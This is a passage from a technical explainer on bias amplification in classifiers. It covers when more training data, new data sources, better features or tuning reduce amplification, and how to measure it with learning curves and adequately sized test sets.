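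| Decision rule | BiasAmp A→T at D = 1 | Accuracy at D = 1 | Accuracy in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable class | 0.139 | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| Draw from the probabilities | 0 on average | about 73% | 77.6% |
| Match the expected rates in each group | 0 | 78.4% | 83.4% |

Matching rates reduces accuracy much less than random drawing does. But in North Carolina, the target rates came from the model's own probabilities, so matching them could not correct errors in those probabilities.

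Using the same threshold for every group is sometimes enough. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that resetting the threshold for each predicted attribute, without using group membership, almost eliminated the bias effects in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. This would not work in the D = 1 example, because the overall class rates are already correct there and the two groups need different thresholds. Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly when a task does not require a hard prediction.

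### Floors that a better model would remove

Amplification can also level off because the model cannot use the added data. Suppose four features together give D = 2, but a model is too simple to use more than one of them. Even with unlimited data, its amplification at ε = 0.3 would level off at 0.139, while a model that used all four could reach 0.040.

Hall and colleagues think something similar explains the strong amplification in their smallest networks, which had to rely on colour inversion, an easy cue. On CIFAR-100, amplification was lowest at a weight decay of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ and rose again with stronger regularization. Accuracy was highest at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, so a developer who tuned weight decay only for accuracy would have got more amplification than necessary.

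For the same reason, the fixed penalty in Bombari and Mondelli's regression keeps amplification from falling below a certain level, however large the training set. Stopping training too early can have the same effect if the model has stalled near what Bachoc and colleagues call a stereotypical predictor.

When amplification levels off as the training set grows, the learning curve alone is not enough to tell whether the remaining amplification is avoidable. If a larger model, a weaker regularization penalty or longer training lowers amplification on the same data, at least part of it was avoidable. If none of them does, irreducible uncertainty is the more likely cause, and better features or a different decision rule would probably help more than additional examples.

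## When collecting more data does not help

Hall and colleagues write that careful tuning of a network's size, regularization and training time can substantially reduce amplification, but only that collecting more training data "may" reduce it. Their curve supports collecting more data only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones and the test data, the training set is already past the size at which amplification peaks, and the features predict the class well enough for the model to rely less on the group.

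Data collection outside the laboratory often breaks at least one of these conditions.

### More records from the same biased source

People often respond to bias by collecting more records about the group with the fewest. Zhioua and colleagues tested this on the Dutch census. They kept 100 men in the training set and raised the number of women from 2 to 100, drawing 50 random samples at each size. They measured the gap between men and women rather than bias amplification. As they added women at random, the gap grew on every measure except AUC. It also grew when they kept 100 women and added men. Other classifiers and datasets gave similar results.

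The explanation is probably the same as for Zhioua and colleagues' sample-size results. A model whose training data includes only two women can learn very little about how women's outcomes differ from men's, so it makes little use of sex in its predictions. They found that sex contributed more to the predictions as the groups became more equal in size.

A model can still dampen bias while the gap in its predictions grows. Suppose the positive rate in the labels is 30 points lower for women than for men, and the gap in the predictions grows from 10 to 25 points. BiasAmp A→T rises from −0.10 to −0.025, which is still negative, so the model dampens the bias, but less than before. The census experiment shows that new records from a biased source can strengthen the link in the predictions, but not that the link becomes stronger than it is in the labels.

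Zhioua and colleagues expect more data about a small group to help when group membership is relevant to the prediction, as in face recognition or the diagnosis of a rare disease. In lending or college admissions, where group membership should have no influence, they expect more records from the same biased source to reinforce the unfair link between group and outcome.

### Adding only favourable examples

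The gap shrank when Zhioua and colleagues added only women with positive outcomes, which changes the distribution of the training data. Suppose a training set contains 100 men, 60 with positive outcomes, and 40 women, 12 with positive outcomes. Adding 30 women with positive outcomes raises the women's rate from 30% to the men's 60%, which removes the link between sex and outcome. Adding 60 raises it to 72%, which reverses the link.

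Sex contributed more and more to the predictions in this experiment too, even though the gap was shrinking. This could be because the link between sex and outcome reversed. If a training set starts with two women and gains only women with positive outcomes, at least 98 of the final 100 women have the positive outcome. Sex is then a strong predictor again, but in women's favour.

The effect on individual predictions can be large. In the example with 30 added women, the number of women with positive outcomes rises from 12 to 42, while the number with negative outcomes stays the same. If the model can use sex and its probabilities are correct for the training data, the added women multiply every woman's predicted odds of a positive outcome by 42/12, or 3.5. A woman with a true probability of 30% now gets a predicted probability of 60%. The model therefore classifies women as positive when their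 true probability is above about 22%, while the threshold for men is still 50%.

Whether this is legitimate depends on why so few women had the positive outcome in the first place:

- If the original collection missed such women, adding them restores the true proportions.
- If the labels record a prejudiced employer's decisions, the additions can offset some of the prejudice. But they consist of women whom the employer did hire, so they may reveal little about the qualified women it rejected. Correcting the labels would be more direct.
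- If the labels are right, as with a disease that really is rarer in women, the additions will lead the model to diagnose too many healthy women.

Hall and colleagues point out that making predictions less biased than the labels may also mean refusing the preferred outcome to qualified members of the advantaged group while granting it to similarly qualified people in the other group. A developer who adds selected examples should therefore keep a test set with the original proportions, since a test set altered in the same way would hide the change.

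### Where targeted additions reduced amplification

The best evidence for collecting more data comes from Wang and colleagues' study of automated grading, which measures amplification directly. English learners with top marks wrote fewer than 1% of the answers in the study's data. A model therefore learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils, and it may treat their way of writing as a sign of scientific knowledge.

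Wang and colleagues chose five test questions with about 200,000 answers each. To simulate a shortage of data, they trained BERT, a small language model, on only 1% of the training answers, or roughly 1,400 per question. A sample of that size would include about 200 answers by English learners, 5 to 26 of them with top marks, depending on the question. They then added 20 top-scoring answers by English learners and tested the model on a large, unchanged test set.

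In some runs, the 20 answers were real ones that the researchers had held back, and in others they were copies of answers already in the training set. For their own method, BRIDGE, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the scientific content of other pupils' top answers in the style of English learners. A second model filtered out answers that did not look like a pupil's work.

The table shows average amplification over ten runs, in the units of Wang and colleagues, which are twice those of BiasAmp A→T.

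| Test question | No additions | 20 real answers | 20 synthetic answers | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 | −0.0014 | 0.0107 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0088 | 0.0097 | 0.0121 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0034 | 0.0031 | 0.0036 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0170 | 0.0170 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0131 | 0.0050 | 0.0119 |
| Average | 0.0119 | 0.0090 | 0.0067 | 0.0117 |

Adding real answers reduced average amplification by about a quarter, and adding synthetic answers reduced it by more than 40%. With the synthetic answers, accuracy changed by no more than about 0.2 percentage points on any question. Adding copies changed the proportions in the training set just as much as adding new answers did, but had almost no effect on average. The benefit therefore seems to come from new content, not simply from a higher share of top marks among English learners.

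The results varied considerably between runs, and the additions did not help on question 4. The reductions from synthetic answers were statistically significant for questions 1 and 5 but not for question 3. The study also did not test 20 answers chosen at random. But if fewer than one answer in 100 is a top answer by an English learner, finding 20 of them through random collection would take more than 2,000 new answers.

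These additions were selected in the same way as the women with positive outcomes in the census experiment, but the grading model did not develop a large bias in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that it never received a pupil's group as an input. It could infer the group only imperfectly, from the writing, so it could not easily apply a lower threshold to English learners as a whole.

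### Data from a new source

A hospital that has used all its own records may add records from another hospital. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding a second source, using nine diagnostic labels and four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital source. They trained one network on a single collection and another on the same collection plus a second one. They then tested both networks on images from both sources, measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

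Accuracy for the worst-served of these four groups fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because the added images came from a hospital that was part of the test. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images constant, accuracy for the worst-served group fell in 51% of comparisons. The extra data therefore helped somewhat, but often not enough to offset the harm from combining sources.

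Combining image collections from different hospitals can harm a classifier by creating a new correlation. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. Once a developer combines the two, knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia, although it doesn't help tell sick from healthy patients within either hospital. Networks can also recognize the hospital very easily. Using only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels, a network distinguished two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

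The hospital is a group cue here, and it is much easier to learn than the disease. In 37 of the 47 cases where the worst group did worse, accuracy rose on images that fitted the link between hospital and disease and fell on images that went against it. Compton and colleagues measured accuracy by group, not amplification. But in the accounting model, the difference in accuracy between these two kinds of image is *g*, the classifier's reliance on the group, so this pattern suggests that the classifier came to rely on the group more.

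Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with an enlarged heart but seldom with pneumonia, which was harder for the networks to recognize. This agrees with Hall and colleagues' finding that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognize than the class. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original.

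Removing healthy patients from the combined data until the disease was equally common at both hospitals gave a better network than the unbalanced data did in 45 of the 47 cases. However, the balanced network did better than one trained on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those.

Combining sources can also create a link between a disease and a social group. Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each, and at neither hospital does sex have anything to do with the disease:

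| | Men | Men with the disease | Women | Women with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 70 | 28 (40%) | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Hospital B | 30 | 3 (10%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Combined | 100 | 31 (31%) | 100 | 19 (19%) |

A model trained on the combined records could learn to diagnose men more readily. If hospital A then tested it only on its own patients, BiasAmp A→T would be zero whatever the model predicted, because the labels there contain no link between sex and diagnosis to amplify. Comparing error rates for men and women directly would be more likely to reveal the problem.

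Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied the same decision with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using 1,500 patient records from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. They measured overall performance by AUC, and they measured a group gap, the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served patient groups. They did not measure amplification.

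The benefit of adding training data from another hospital depended on the pair of hospitals. With logistic regression, adding one hospital's records raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third. To predict which sources would help, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily it could do so, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict the drop in performance.

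Adding data from a source that improves overall performance can still widen the accuracy gap between groups. At hospital 199, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, whereas adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But the records from similar hospitals also widened the accuracy gap from 0.198 to 0.448, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same strategy narrowed the gap from 0.329 to 0.050, while adding a mixture of records from all the hospitals widened it to 0.414.

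Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the result at hospital 199. Black patients were only 1% of patients at one of the 12 hospitals, which would be four people in a test set of 400. One changed prediction would change the measured accuracy for Black patients by 25 percentage points. The AUC results are therefore more reliable than the gaps between groups as evidence that adding a data source can do harm.

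### More examples without better features

More examples also do little good if the features contain little information about the class. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, compared adding features with adding training data. Adding features improved fairness by 38% on average and also raised accuracy. Adding training data did not improve fairness and could worsen it when the features were insufficient. Their fairness measures compare groups and do not measure amplification.

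The accounting model suggests that, as the training set grows, a classifier with informative features can replace random guesses with correct predictions. If the features mainly reveal the group, the classifier can only replace guessing with reliance on the group. The table adds a classifier of the second kind to the earlier invented example, again at ε = 0.3.

| Training set | *c* | *g* | *r* | BiasAmp A→T | Accuracy |
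|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.17 | 0.61 |
| Large, informative features | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.014 | 0.97 |
| Large, uninformative features | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.18 | 0.82 |

In the last row, additional data raise accuracy by 21 percentage points but turn bias dampening into strong bias amplification. Irreducible uncertainty keeps amplification high however many examples the classifier receives, so it never reaches the falling part of the curve. A developer who tracked only accuracy would think the new data had helped.

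New features can prevent bias amplification only if they help predict the class within each group. In a lending model, for example, a detailed payment history may help distinguish reliable borrowers from unreliable ones in every group. A postcode may mostly indicate which group an applicant belongs to, so adding it could make the model rely more on group membership.

### Larger collections from the web

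Developers of general-purpose image models often enlarge their training sets by collecting more images and captions from the web. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 models trained on either LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-caption pairs, or LAION-2B, which has 2 billion. The models followed the design of CLIP, which learns to match images with text and can classify an image by choosing the description that fits it best.

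Birhane and colleagues showed the models photographs of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The models had to choose among eight descriptions, including "human being", "animal" and "criminal". Models trained on the larger dataset were less likely to label people as apes but more likely to choose "criminal".

The effect on particular groups depended on the size of the model:

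| Change in the probability of "criminal" with the larger dataset | Black men | Latino men |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | +65% | +69% |
| Smaller models | −20% | −47% |

Nothing in the photographs makes "criminal" a correct label for anyone, so these results show differences in how models misclassify groups. They do not measure amplification, because the study did not compare the models' choices with the link between race and crime in the training captions. A model could have become more biased because the captions were more biased, because it learned an existing link better, or because it exaggerated the link.

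Some evidence suggests that the captions had changed. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier paper by Birhane and three co-authors, audited the text of the two datasets. The rate of hateful content and negative stereotypes was nearly 12% higher in the larger one, according to the Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a senior fellow. In the same paper, a model labelled 21.2% of Black women "criminal" with the smaller dataset and 41.3% with the larger.

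A 12% increase in hateful text seems too small to account for a near doubling by itself, and it cannot explain why the smaller models in the 2024 study moved in the opposite direction on the same data. Training length may have contributed. The model file names indicate that the LAION-400M models were trained for about 32 passes over their data, or roughly 13 billion images, while the LAION-2B models processed 32 billion or more. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of more distinct images.

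Later findings on dataset size are mixed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews another comparison of models trained on the two LAION datasets, in which training on the larger one doubled gender skew and significantly increased race skew. These skews are also measures of gaps between groups. But Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs each and found that dataset size had no significant effect on bias.

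Ghate and colleagues tested whether CLIP models, which represent each image and text as a list of numbers, place one group closer to pleasant images and words than another. They did not measure amplification or a gap in predictions. The choice of training dataset mattered much more than its size. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to show stronger bias, and the increase was largest for a dataset filtered by a neural network. The comparison dataset, which had the weakest bias of the main collections, replaced people's names in its captions with a generic term.

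Their result does not rule out an effect of size on social bias. The analysis combined tests about race, gender and age with tests about flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, so a change limited to the social tests could have been hard to detect. It also adjusted for differences between families of datasets, so if bias increased when a developer moved to a larger dataset from another family, much of that increase would count as an effect of the family rather than size.

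Training-set size may matter more for subtle biases. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied how CLIP models associate faces with character traits. The larger the training set, the more closely the structure of these associations resembled that of human prejudices. They measured similarity to people, not amplification, but their result fits the census experiments, in which models needed enough data to learn a bias before they could reproduce it.

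## How to tell whether more data will help

A developer can estimate the effect of more data by training on subsets of the existing data of different sizes and extrapolating the trend. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) developed this approach for gaps in error between groups in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, and it applies only partly to bias amplification.

### Three parts of a group gap

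Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model on many different samples of the same size, then takes a majority vote of the models for each person. Chen and colleagues use this vote to divide each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Model bias, a technical term unrelated to dataset bias, is the error that arises where the majority vote differs from the best predictor, often because the model is too simple. Variance comes from individual models straying from the vote because each saw a different sample. With N, B and V for the three parts and subscripts for the two groups, the gap is

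$$\text{gap}=\left|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\right|$$

More training examples reduce variance and may also reduce the bias of a flexible model, but they do not reduce noise or correct the bias of a model that is too simple. If one group has more noise and the other has more variance, the two differences can cancel in a small sample, giving both groups similar error rates. Adding data will then make the error rates diverge, because it reduces the variance but not the noise.

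To predict the effect of more data, Chen and colleagues fit a learning curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_a(n_a)=\alpha_a\,n_a^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples from group *a*. α and β determine how large the removable error is and how fast it shrinks as *n* grows. The error floor, δ, is the noise plus any model bias that would remain with unlimited data.

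As an invented example, let the error be 3*n*^(−0.5) + 0.14 for women and 1.5*n*^(−0.5) + 0.10 for men.

| Training examples per group | Error, women | Error, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.440 | 0.250 | 0.190 |
| 2,500 | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 0.115 | 0.055 |
| Unlimited | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.040 |

Going from 100 to 2,500 examples per group narrows the gap by 0.12. Adding more data after that could narrow it by only another 0.03, because the gap can't fall below the 0.04 difference between the two floors. If the women's floor were 0.08, the gap would close at 5,625 examples per group, and with more data than that, men would be increasingly worse off than women.

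### Results on real data

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census records, using a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model did not use sex as an input. They averaged results over 50 random splits of the data. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the false negative rate (the share of high earners the model missed) shrank by 40%. From the fitted curves, they estimated that with unlimited data this gap would be about 0.04 and the gap in the false positive rate would be about 0.08.

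With 80% of the records used for training, the two gaps were already about 0.06 and 0.08. More records of the same kind would therefore have narrowed the first gap a little and left the second unchanged. Even the first prediction is uncertain, because the false-negative rate for women had a margin of error of ±0.064.

These error gaps alone do not show whether the model amplified bias. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the records had high incomes. Combined with the published error rates, those figures imply that the model predicted high incomes for about 26% of men and 8.5% of women. The gap between men and women was slightly smaller in the predictions than in the labels, giving a BiasAmp A→T of about −0.01. The model therefore weakened the link between sex and income, even though it missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men.

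Chen and colleagues found a group of patients in hospital records for whom more training data seemed unlikely to help. When their model predicted deaths among cancer patients in intensive care, its error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, and larger training sets did not reliably reduce the errors. They recommended collecting more features instead, such as laboratory results.

### Where extrapolation goes wrong

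The floor is the hardest part of the curve to estimate, because the removable error usually dominates at the sizes a developer can test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their results illustrates it. A model that predicted book ratings from review text had a squared error of 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. The fitted floors were 0.0011 and 0.0013, so the researchers concluded that more data might eliminate the gap. But floors that low would mean that a review's text determines its rating almost perfectly, which is hard to believe.

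Amplification may also not fit a curve of the form α*n*^(−β) + δ, which can only fall or only rise as *n* grows. Hall and colleagues found that amplification rose and then fell. In the next invented example, the groups are equally large, so amplification is the share of all predictions that are errors toward the group's pattern, 10*n*^(−0.5), minus the share that are errors against it, 500/*n*.

| Training examples | Errors toward the pattern | Errors against it | Accuracy | BiasAmp A→T |
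|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 14.1% | 10.0% | 75.9% | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% | 0.050 |
| 40,000 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 93.8% | 0.038 |
| 160,000 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 97.2% | 0.022 |

A developer with only 5,000 examples would see amplification rising and conclude that more data does harm, while one who started at 40,000 would see a steady benefit. Extending the second developer's curve back to 2,500 examples, with a floor of zero, gives an amplification of 0.11, but the true value is 0. A small team that relied on this curve would expect quadrupling its data to reduce amplification, but amplification would rise to 0.05.

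Fitting a separate curve to each kind of error would avoid this mistake here, since both kinds fall steadily and only their difference has a peak. It would not help if either curve were irregular. Yan and colleagues found that standard formulas fit irregular learning curves significantly worse. They also note that earlier attempts to choose between models by extrapolating their curves often did no better than simply comparing the last measured points.

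### A test with the data already in hand

It is safer to measure amplification at several training-set sizes and give most weight to the results from the largest few. With 40,000 training examples, a developer could train on 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and all 40,000. Each set should contain the previous one and keep the same proportions of classes and groups.

The whole series needs repeating with different random draws and different training seeds. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on census records 50 times under each of several conditions. The gap between groups varied widely from run to run, while overall performance barely changed. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples, and very little from the network's initial weights.

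The gap also jumped between successive epochs of a single run, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the spread across epochs as a substitute for the spread across runs. This saves a lot of computing with a large model, but it misses the variation that comes from drawing a different training sample. The subsampling test has a similar problem at the full 40,000 examples. Every draw is the same, so the spread between runs will look too small.

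Each size also needs two training schedules, one with the same number of updates at every size and one with the same number of epochs. Hall and colleagues kept the number of updates equal, and *Representation Matters* (2021), a study of how group sizes affect error, did nearly the same. Both also kept the other training settings fixed. A regularization penalty that suits 40,000 examples may be wrong for 1,250, so a developer should retune it at every size, using validation data separate from the final test set. Otherwise the curve will mix the effects of more data and poor tuning.

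The plot should show amplification beside accuracy, each group's error rate, and accuracy on the examples that go against the group's pattern. Some likely results suggest different next steps:

| Result at the largest sizes | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|
| Amplification falls under both schedules | Collect more from the same source |
| It falls only with equal epochs | Train longer on the existing data first |
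| It rises, but accuracy on exceptions to the pattern improves | Try a larger batch before deciding, as the peak may be near |
| It rises, and accuracy on exceptions does not improve | Look for better class cues |
| It is flat but responds to tuning | Tune the model |
| It is flat and does not respond to tuning | Change the features or the decision rule |

A developer can check whether an apparent rise is real by using a test that Yan and colleagues applied to error curves. They compared every pair of training-set sizes, matched runs by random seed, and lowered the significance threshold as the number of comparisons grew. Six sizes make 15 pairs, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.003.

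### How large the test set must be

Suppose a developer compares two models on the same test set, with two classes and equally large groups. The difference in their amplification is the share of examples that the second model moves into the group's favoured class minus the share it moves out. The true labels cancel. If the models disagree on a share *q* of the examples and their scores differ by *d*, the standard error with *m* test examples is

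$$\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{m}}$$

For *d* = 0.02, this gives the following test-set sizes:

| Examples on which the models disagree | Size at which 0.02 equals the 95% margin of error | Size that detects a true difference of 0.02 four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 40% | 3,800 | 7,800 |

The middle column is a bare minimum, because the test would still miss a true difference of 0.02 about half the time. A few thousand examples are enough in most of these cases if the groups are the same size. If the models disagree equally often in both groups, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many examples when one group makes up 10% of the test set, and about 25 times as many when it makes up 1%. With very small groups, the test can be impossible. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes random splits in which a group defined by several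 attributes had no members in the test set.

The same formula works for a single model's amplification, with the total error rate in place of *q* and the score in place of *d*. A model with a 20% error rate therefore needs about 1,900 test examples before a score of 0.02 exceeds the margin of error.

### Why a large test set is not enough

Those figures cover only the uncertainty from the test set. Rudoler and colleagues studied what happens when the training sample varies too. They distinguish the fairness of one fitted model from data fairness, a property of the process that produced the data. In one simulation, the process contained no gap between the groups, but a model could pick up a chance gap from its training sample. They drew 1,000 training sets at each of nine sizes, from 100 to 2,000 examples, and tested every model on test sets of 250 to 4,000 examples.

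Enlarging the test set while keeping the training set small could make the conclusions worse. The larger test set gave a more precise estimate of the gap the model had acquired by chance, so the confidence interval narrowed around that gap and more often excluded the true value of zero. A developer could then blame the data source for a gap caused by an unlucky training sample.

Rudoler and colleagues correct the estimate by measuring the model's errors against the recorded outcomes in the test set and using a second model to predict group membership. When both models had the right form, nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap 91.7% of the time after training on 500 examples and 95.0% after 10,000. When both had the wrong form, the intervals contained it only 67.9% and 72.0% of the time, so more data barely helped.

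The correction works for average probabilities. Under the assumptions Rudoler and colleagues make, it has no effect for hard predictions, so the interval is the same as for the single fitted model. BiasAmp A→T uses hard predictions, so a developer who wants to know how much the metric depends on the training sample has to retrain on different samples.

### Alternatives to collecting more

Of the alternatives to collecting more data, tuning usually takes the least extra work. Hall and colleagues advise choosing a model's size, regularization and training schedule by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training the model on one part of the data and testing it on another. Developers already tune for accuracy this way, so they would only have to record bias amplification as well.

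The setting that gives the best accuracy may not give the least amplification. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for accuracy and 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ for amplification, both above their standard setting of 10⁻⁴. A sensible compromise is to find the settings whose accuracy is indistinguishable from the best and choose the one with the least amplification.

Changing the model's size looks less promising. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ResNets of 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets and found no consistent gain in fairness from larger models. It recommends fixing a moderate size and tuning the optimization settings instead. It measured group gaps and worst-group performance, so amplification could still follow the V shape that Hall and colleagues found.

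Another option is to use the existing data selectively. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, tested this on Colour-MNIST, in which each handwritten digit usually appears in its own colour. They varied the share of images in the usual colour (0%, 75%, 95% or 99%) and trained classifiers on budgets of 100, 500, 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 images. They compared three ways of using each budget:

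- a random subset
- a reweighted subset, in which images in the usual colour counted for less during training
- a balanced subset, with equal numbers of images in the usual colour and in other colours

Rebalancing improved accuracy under colour bias, and the gains were larger when the bias was stronger. The choice of images can therefore matter as well as their number. But strong bias limits the size of a balanced set. At 99% bias, a pool of 50,000 images contains only about 500 in other colours, enough for a balanced set of 1,000. To build larger sets, Wilson and colleagues had to add altered copies of images.

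The experiment measured accuracy, not amplification. With real groups, balancing can also distort label rates that were accurate, as can adding selected examples. Wilson and colleagues warn that discarding too much data may amplify bias.

A developer who wants to help one group can check in advance whether more examples from that group are likely to make a difference. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on training sets of constant size while raising one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training set included none from that source.

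The distance between the two groups in the pretrained model's internal representation of the images or text was a better guide to the benefit of more data than a group's rarity in the earlier training data or the model's initial performance on that group. Neither of those predicted the benefit. The distance can be measured without retraining, but it predicts changes in accuracy and loss, not amplification.

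### The need for group labels

Measuring amplification requires knowing which group each test example belongs to, and tuning for low amplification requires the same for the validation set. Hall and colleagues mention this as a drawback of their advice. Organisations may not have this information, and may not want to build a model that guesses people's gender or ethnicity.

A developer needs group labels in the training set only to balance it, reweight it or keep group proportions exactly equal across subsamples. Random subsampling keeps the proportions approximately equal without labels. An organisation could therefore ask a few thousand people to state their group for testing and leave the rest of its records unlabelled.

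Mistakes in the group labels tend to make amplification look smaller than it is. If 5% of the group labels are wrong at random and the groups are equally large, the gaps in the labels and in the predictions both shrink by a tenth, so a true score of 0.050 appears as 0.045. Guessed labels can cause worse errors. A program that infers gender from hair or clothing may fail on the same people as the classifier under test, which makes the size and direction of the error hard to predict.
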